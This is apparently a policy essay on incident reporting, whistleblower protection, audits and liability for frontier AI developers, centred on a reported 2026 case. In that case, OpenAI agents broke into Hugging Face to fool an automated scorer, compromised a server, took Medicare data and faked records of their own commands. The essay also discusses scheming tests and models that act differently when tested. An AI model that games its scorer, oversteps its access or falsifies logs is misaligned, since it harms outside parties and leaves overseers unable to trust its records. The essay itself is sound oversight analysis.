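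OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spend six days at its offices. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. From these they established, as they could not have from network logs, that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

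This work had considerable limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded whether the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and fixes were adequate (Greenblatt, 2026). A regulator would want to ask about all of those. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own commands, though every fake the investigators saw was a small test.

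Blumenthal (2026), in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. METR was more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and OpenAI very forthcoming. That seems fair by the standards of voluntary access, since OpenAI twice invited the team back when its data proved incomplete. METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. It admits, however, that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, because access would not depend on an invitation.

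According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower initial inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot fine anyone, already works this way. It usually publishes a preliminary report about a month after an air accident and its findings on the cause a year or more later.

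### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, with reports on six earlier incidents. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure: OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
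- Cases that need a minor investigation: within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, such as those affecting outsiders: no fixed deadline.

This would be much faster than OpenAI's previous practice. According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company had known about three of the six incidents since 25 May, 114 days before it published them. It had known about another for 69 days and another for 38. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. It now intends to publish even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

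The framework is weakest for the most serious cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone into the track for large investigations, which has no deadline. The time needed to explain a complex case does not justify delaying disclosure that it happened. OpenAI also decides which track each case belongs in, and it warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

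Even a voluntary framework gives outsiders specific questions to ask. Two days after the framework was published, an employee in the Australian minister's office emailed Services Australia to suggest finding out which of its tracks the Medicare breach was in and whether OpenAI would publish it.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

Legislators designing a mandatory reporting rule have to decide which events trigger a report, including whether near misses count, how quickly it is due, who receives it and how much the public sees. The table compares these choices in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice.

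| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Much the same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Violations of fundamental rights. Serious cybersecurity breaches |
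| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the state's financial regulator | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report by the office | No routine publication of reports |
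| Near misses | Only under the deception trigger | Only under the deception trigger | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident |

The July break-in killed and injured nobody, so in California only the deception trigger could require a report. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not their developer. Greenblatt's summary would support that argument, because it describes the agents as only rarely seeming motivated to deceive humans. The state's right to a report might then depend on the agents' motives. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

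The EU's trigger for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the rules may not cover the unreleased research model that did most of the work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The wiki posts don't fit neatly into any EU category.

A better trigger would rely on facts that an engineer can check within a day, such as whether an agent got outside its permitted environment, used a credential that nobody had given it, or interfered with its own monitoring. Each of these can happen without any damage, so the rule would cover near misses. It would also produce many trivial reports, which a regulator could limit by requiring immediate notice only when an agent reaches someone else's system or gains administrator control, and a monthly list of everything else. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the compromised server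 on 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The deadline is easier to set if the law separates notice from explanation. A company could have 72 hours to report what it knows, a month to give a fuller account and longer to explain the cause. The 72 hours should start when any employee responsible for security or safety recognises the event, which would remove the incentive to avoid telling managers. The company should warn affected outsiders at the same time, through a contact address that someone checks at weekends.

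In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government body receiving reports needs to be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it, and remain independent. An emergency office can probably keep secrets but would have to hire people with technical expertise. Kolt and colleagues would also share safety information with independent experts and with other developers, but only those that contribute reports themselves, which gives companies a reason to take part. This condition makes more sense for technical details than for urgent warnings. Withholding a warning from the developer that reports least would be a mistake, because that developer may be the most likely to repeat the accident.

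The public needs to know the company's name, the date, the kind of failure and how long the company took to notice it, but not how to carry out an attack that would still work. California's annual summary leaves out the companies' names, which may encourage reporting but prevents customers and voters from comparing developers.

### Punishment, candour and the aviation system

People report fewer of their own mistakes if a report can be used to punish them, but a promise never to punish anyone who reports would also protect people who were reckless. US aviation has used a compromise between the two since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning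 did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards and issue alerts, remove identifying details, and add the report to a public database.

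The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

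NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, without removing the names. The protection therefore covers only honest mistakes that didn't lead to an accident.

The system has collected more than two million reports, so people in aviation evidently trust it. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Fatal accidents have become rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have also improved. Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show whether a given mistake is becoming more common.

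There is better evidence that protection increases reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who report mistakes and to penalise those who do not, with exceptions for gross negligence. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports from controllers in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The new duty to report must account for part of that increase. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which suggests that controllers had not been reporting most such events.

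### Why AI companies may behave differently

Pilots file tens of thousands of reports a year, so removing the name from one makes it reasonably anonymous. Only a few companies train frontier models, so anyone in the industry could guess which one had reported that 1,200 of its agents had built a message board. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing the next crash because they could die in it, whereas a developer's near miss mainly threatens other people.

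Competition also discourages developers from disclosing incidents, because a useful report on misalignment may reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts of its agents' raw reasoning, to protect intellectual property. Airlines, by contrast, compete on price and routes, so they gain little by keeping quiet about a confusing approach chart.

The aviation bargain is also hard to apply to companies. A suspended licence can end a pilot's career, so immunity from suspension gives pilots a strong reason to report. Immunity from a small fine would give a frontier developer little reason to report, while immunity from all liability would be far too generous to a company that may have endangered thousands of people. However, there are few frontier developers, so a regulator can inspect each of them and notice when one reports suspiciously little.

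The bargain could work better for the companies' thousands of engineers, whose position is closer to a pilot's. If an engineer promptly reports an honest mistake to a separate body, the law could protect them from penalties and dismissal while leaving the company liable for the harm. The on-call staff who let the June run continue would then have had a reason to write down their doubts within days. As in aviation, the protection should not cover crimes, deliberate violations or concealment.

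In California, the emergency office receives incident reports and the attorney general brings the cases, which partly separates the recipient from the enforcer. But the office may pass reports on to other state agencies, so developers have less reason to trust it with their reports than pilots have to trust NASA with theirs.

### Whom an employee can tell

A reporting rule depends on the company to report itself. If the company doesn't, an employee may be the only person who can tell anyone outside, and some employees have better options for doing so than others.

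SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of law but not dangers that are legal.

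Suppose a member of OpenAI's security team had decided in August that Australia should be told about the Medicare breach immediately. SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because the theft of non-sensitive statistics falls far short of a catastrophic risk. Services Australia is also not on the list of permitted recipients. She could have complained to her managers, but they already knew about the breach.

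The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would reach further. It would cover all employees, former staff and contractors, and would let them report to federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress or their own managers. They could report security flaws that might let foreigners steal AI technology, as well as violations of federal law. They could also report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if that failure broke no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could get reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill does not offer rewards for reporting.

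Companies also have their own policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites reports about AI safety and treats retaliation as misconduct. After the break-in, fifteen state attorneys general nevertheless demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

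In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the risks from AI.

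Equity can discourage reporting without any such clause. An employee whose shares could be worth millions loses money when a scandal lowers the company's value, even if nobody retaliates. A law that voids the contract leaves this financial interest in place, and that is the main argument for paying whistleblowers.

### Whether rewards work

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of who uncovers corporate wrongdoing. It examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent). Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

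Money seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive between 15 and 30 per cent of what the government recovers. This makes rewards much more available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The whole gap cannot be attributed to rewards, because health care differs from other industries in more than their availability and the sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

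Later studies come closer to isolating the effect:

- In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied the rewards that Congress introduced for securities cases in 2010. They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed under state laws, and estimated that the change reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent.
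- In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis studied successful lawsuits over fraud against the US Medicare programme. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements deterred nearly $19 billion in further spending over five years. He chose cases that had succeeded, so the average lawsuit probably deters less.

These figures do not transfer directly to AI. Fraud leaves invoices and accounts, and a court can value the loss, while the evidence that a model is dangerous may be a disputed test result. Whistleblower rewards still increase the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty can deter.

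AI safety would need a different way of calculating whistleblower rewards. The securities programme pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000. An engineer with $5 million in equity and a 10 per cent chance of losing it has an expected loss of $500,000, before counting the damage to her career. A near miss may lead to no penalty, so reporting one, which is the most useful kind of warning, might earn nothing. Payments from a public fund, set on a fixed scale according to the danger revealed, would suit catastrophic risk better.

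Rewards attract many reports, and the most common objection is that they attract false ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. This wastes staff time, but the agency pays only for information that leads to a successful case, and it can bar people who persistently make frivolous claims. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined the quality of claims using court rulings that changed how easily whistleblowers could collect under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or the defendant settled a larger share of them. One would expect that share to fall if money mainly attracted baseless claims.

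Rewards might also encourage employees to go straight to the government, leaving the company no chance to fix the problem, or to wait for the danger to grow because a bigger case pays more. The securities programme discourages employees from bypassing the company by letting them report internally first. If they then go to the agency within 120 days, it uses the date of the internal report when deciding on a reward. For AI the period should be much shorter, and the reward should fall if the employee delays.

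The more serious objection for frontier AI is that secrets could leak. A whistleblower's files might include model weights or a method for making a weapon, and an agency with poor security could lose them to a foreign government. This is a good reason to protect only disclosures made to a few secure recipients. Federal trade secrets law already takes this approach. It gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, but Congress could extend it to them. An employee would rarely need to hand over the dangerous material itself. A description of a test, its date and the names of those who saw the result would be enough for an investigator to demand the rest from the company.

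## Checking developers' claims: independent audits

In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims and practices, ideally before anything has gone wrong. Unlike whistleblowing, an audit doesn't depend on an employee noticing a problem and taking the risk of reporting it.

### What an audit adds to a model test

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies has been model testing. An evaluator gets access to a model for a few days or weeks and checks whether it can, for example, write working attack code. But a developer runs many models at once, and the evaluator may see only the safest. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so even a perfect test of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

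*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. It can also happen when a developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test. Models that are safe separately may also become dangerous when software links them. Or a company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could get the model without the public version's safeguards.

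Auditors should therefore examine the whole company, including its security, its computing hardware, the models it uses only internally and how its staff make safety decisions. They would read decision records and interview people to learn whether staff follow the written procedures. In June, an auditor at OpenAI could have asked about two things that testing a model cannot reveal: what on-call staff were supposed to do if agents built a message board, and whether the leaders responsible for incident response would hear about it.

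Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft report, but not rewrite its conclusions. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can each report no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much they can rely on an audit's result.

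| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, including versions with safety filters off, and a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Dangers that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
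| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to models' internals, records of tests, decisions and incidents, and staff interviews | Staff ran the tests as described and followed the release procedure in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to every model, process and decision, and continuous monitoring | The company has not hidden a major training run or cut corners on a large scale | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties |
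| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It roughly estimates that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing, so a shortage of skilled auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test AI models and would get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

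A customer choosing a coding assistant may need only level 1, but a regulator deciding whether a developer can safely continue training a dangerous model needs at least level 3, because the developer then has the strongest reason to hide something. Audits at levels 3 and 4 would therefore be the most useful for catastrophic risk, but nobody can carry them out yet. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon, and that level 4 was not yet feasible.

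Audits also go out of date. A company's governance may need a thorough check only once or twice a year, but a new model or a serious incident should lead to another review. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and expire when those change materially.

### Internal auditors

Banks and listed companies usually employ internal auditors to check their colleagues' work. These auditors report to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how this could work at a frontier developer. Internal auditors can work year-round and see secrets that the company would not show to an outsider.

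Auditors could examine a developer's models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including who can approve or stop a release. Checks on models are the most expensive and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance changes slowly, and auditors need little specialist knowledge of AI to check it. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on developers cover governance. It therefore looks like a good place to start, even though a well-governed company can still build a dangerous model.

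A company can staff internal audit with its own employees, outsource it, or employ a head of audit who works with outside specialists. The third option lets it keep the most sensitive information among employees. In each case, the auditors answer to the board, which can keep a bad report private. Internal audit therefore helps directors who want to know about problems, but it does little to reassure outsiders who doubt that the directors do.

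### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with lasting, employee-level access to a developer. This arrangement is meant to combine an internal auditor's view of the company with an outsider's freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic delivered first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede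 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that redactions must fall into narrow categories defined in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but makes it harder for the six evaluators to get a second opinion.

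On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
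- Staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less access than an employee has. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

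The criticism seems fair as a reading of the pledge, but Apollo's study may be more informative than a broader one because readers will see which of four specific claims held up.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. An evaluator who hears only from employees who aren't afraid to talk will get a misleading picture. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A law could go further and protect anyone who answers an auditor's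 questions.

### Who the auditor depends on

The main problem in designing an audit is that the auditor usually depends on the company it examines. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do an honest job, but if it offends Anthropic, it could lose that joint business as well as the audit fee.

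An evaluator that declines a fee still has a conflict of interest. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but its worry about discouraging future invitations affected what it wrote. An evaluator whose reputation and research depend on access to frontier models has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that have them.

Financial auditors have rules for limiting their dependence on any one client. A common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's income. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that level because there are so few developers. An accounting firm with many other clients could do so more easily than a specialist nonprofit, but the specialist probably understands the models better.

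### The Gujarat experiment

Good evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. An auditor visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

The system had formal safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing it to lose its certificate for false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

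Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
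- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

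Under the old system, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant was complying. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while re-checks of the same plants found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

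Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

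The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people re-checking them.

### Applying it to a market with few auditors and few clients

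In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of similar plants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the developers' models.

Central payment should carry over well to AI. A regulator could charge every frontier developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. The levy would be easy to collect from so few companies, and even several million dollars a year for each audit would be a small expense for them. Brundage and colleagues also list payment by insurers or large customers, but do not recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best. The law would also have to guarantee auditors access, because otherwise a developer could still shut out an auditor it disliked.

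Random assignment is harder because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive, so a regulator could randomly assign each developer a team from a short list of qualified ones for three years. The developer could object to a team with a specific conflict of interest, such as a contract with a rival, but could not choose the replacement. Preventing the developer from influencing the draw matters more than making it truly random.

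Re-checks are perhaps the most useful feature to copy, but they need adapting. In Gujarat the engineers measured the same chemicals at the same outlets. A frontier developer may have changed its model by the time a second team arrives, so it would have to preserve the version the first team tested.

The second team could repeat some of the tests and interviews. One team must be wrong if they disagree about whether a log exists, but both may have made reasonable judgments if they disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore suit factual findings but could harm forecasts, because auditors would learn to predict what the second team will say.

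### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an auditor would lose a $5 million contract by reporting honestly, and there is a 20 per cent chance of an independent re-check that would expose a false report. The test from the earlier discussion of penalties, p × S > G, also applies to auditors. To deter a false report, the expected penalty must exceed $5 million, so the penalty itself must exceed $25 million. The table shows how this figure changes.

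| What the auditor would lose by being honest | Chance that a re-check exposes a false report | Penalty needed, more than |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | $25 million |
| $5 million | 50% | $10 million |
| $5 million | 10%, because re-checks happen 20% of the time and catch half of false reports | $50 million |
| $25 million, from five years of renewals | 20% | $125 million |
| $500,000 | 20% | $2.5 million |

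A small nonprofit could not pay most of these penalties, and a large penalty would also frighten honest auditors who might make a mistake. Losing its accreditation would cost an audit firm only the value of its other work. If that work is worth $10 million, a 20 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $2 million, less than the $5 million contract.

Reducing the auditor's temptation to misreport is therefore better. If a regulator assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the auditor loses no income by reporting honestly. The penalty then only has to be large enough to deter auditors from taking bribes or skipping work.

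### What a law should settle

Audit rules for frontier AI are new, and legislators have been reluctant to pass them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, with an allowance for those that cannot find a qualified assessor. Illinois SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act provide for independent audits of frontier developers.

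Describing auditors as "independent" provides little assurance, since Gujarat's auditors were formally independent too. Readers can judge each of these texts by looking for answers to five questions.

| Question | Answer that repeats Gujarat's mistake | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer pays the auditor directly | A levy on all developers funds a central pool |
| Who appoints? | The developer chooses, and can switch auditors | A regulator assigns an auditor for a fixed term |
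| How often? | Once a year, on dates known in advance | Yearly, with surprise re-checks and a new review after a major change or incident |
| What does the public see? | A statement that the company passed | The scope, assurance level, conclusions and limits on access |
| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing, or a private letter | A deadline for repairs, then an order from someone who can restrict the model |

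The FRONTIER Act has a strong answer to the last question, at least for the gravest findings, because an audit could supply the evidence the Commerce Secretary would need to suspend a model. Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, though, much depends on whether a developer can hire and dismiss its own auditor, since under the FRONTIER Act that control could keep the evidence from ever reaching the Secretary.

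Two California bills focus on the auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and each body would report to the legislature every year. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could revoke a body's approval if it lost its independence, but approved bodies might still compete for developers' business by being lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat.

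AB 1405, also in its 2025 version, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing AI audits required by state law. The public could report misconduct to the agency, and an auditor could not take a job with a company within a year of auditing it. The bill would not itself require any developer to be audited. It would be most useful alongside a law that did, because a regulator would struggle to assign auditors without knowing who they are.

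### Whether the science is good enough

Critics say that auditors cannot certify what nobody knows how to measure. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute said in July 2025 that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. These tests look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers who design them reply that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they do not show how it will normally behave.

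The criticism is strongest where catastrophic risk is greatest. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, in which case a clean result is weak evidence that it is safe. Brundage and colleagues accept that a model could behave worse than anything an evaluator finds. No auditor should currently certify that a powerful model will never turn against its developer.

But much of an audit does not depend on this science. An auditor can find out whether staff ran a promised test, whether anyone read the alerts, and whether agents could reach the internet from a supposedly closed environment. Ordinary failures like these contributed a great deal to the events of 2026. Auditors can also improve the weaker tests by writing down beforehand what result would count as a failure, so that neither they nor the developer can reinterpret the result later.

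### False comfort

A bad audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop worrying. Enron's auditors did not prevent its collapse, and the public still tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, though auditors don't promise that. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

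Krell is right about the scale. METR had between 21 and 50 staff in January, so putting six people at each of five developers would occupy most or all of them. He would still rather have a team of six than none, and a small team can find serious problems if it chooses where to look. But its audit gives false comfort when readers assume that the team checked everything.

Auditors should publish the limits of an audit as prominently as its conclusions. If they read 5 per cent of a developer's incident reports, the first page should include that figure, any interviews the company refused, and the date after which nobody should rely on the findings. Companies will not advertise these details voluntarily, so a law would have to forbid them from publicising an audit's conclusions without its limits.

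## Making developers pay for harm: civil liability

An audit can reveal a dangerous gap in a developer's safeguards, but closing it may cost billions of dollars. Civil liability gives the developer a financial reason to close it. People who have been harmed can sue under tort law, which covers injuries that do not arise from a broken contract, and a court can order whoever caused the harm to compensate them.

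### How liability is meant to prevent harm

A developer that never pays for accidents keeps the profit from a risky release while strangers bear most of the danger. If it expects to pay, it has to count that danger among its own costs.

Negligence and strict liability create different incentives for a developer that is already careful. A developer that has taken every precaution required under Learned Hand's formula owes nothing in negligence if an accident happens anyway, but it must still pay for the harm under strict liability.

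Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution with a new agent, but the agent still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million, and the developer expects to earn $15 million. It would release the agent under negligence, because other people would bear the remaining risk, but not under strict liability. Holding the agent back is right if its total value to everyone is about $15 million, but wrong if customers would gain far more than they pay. US negligence law handles such decisions poorly because, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, it does not count declining to build or release a system as a reasonable precaution.

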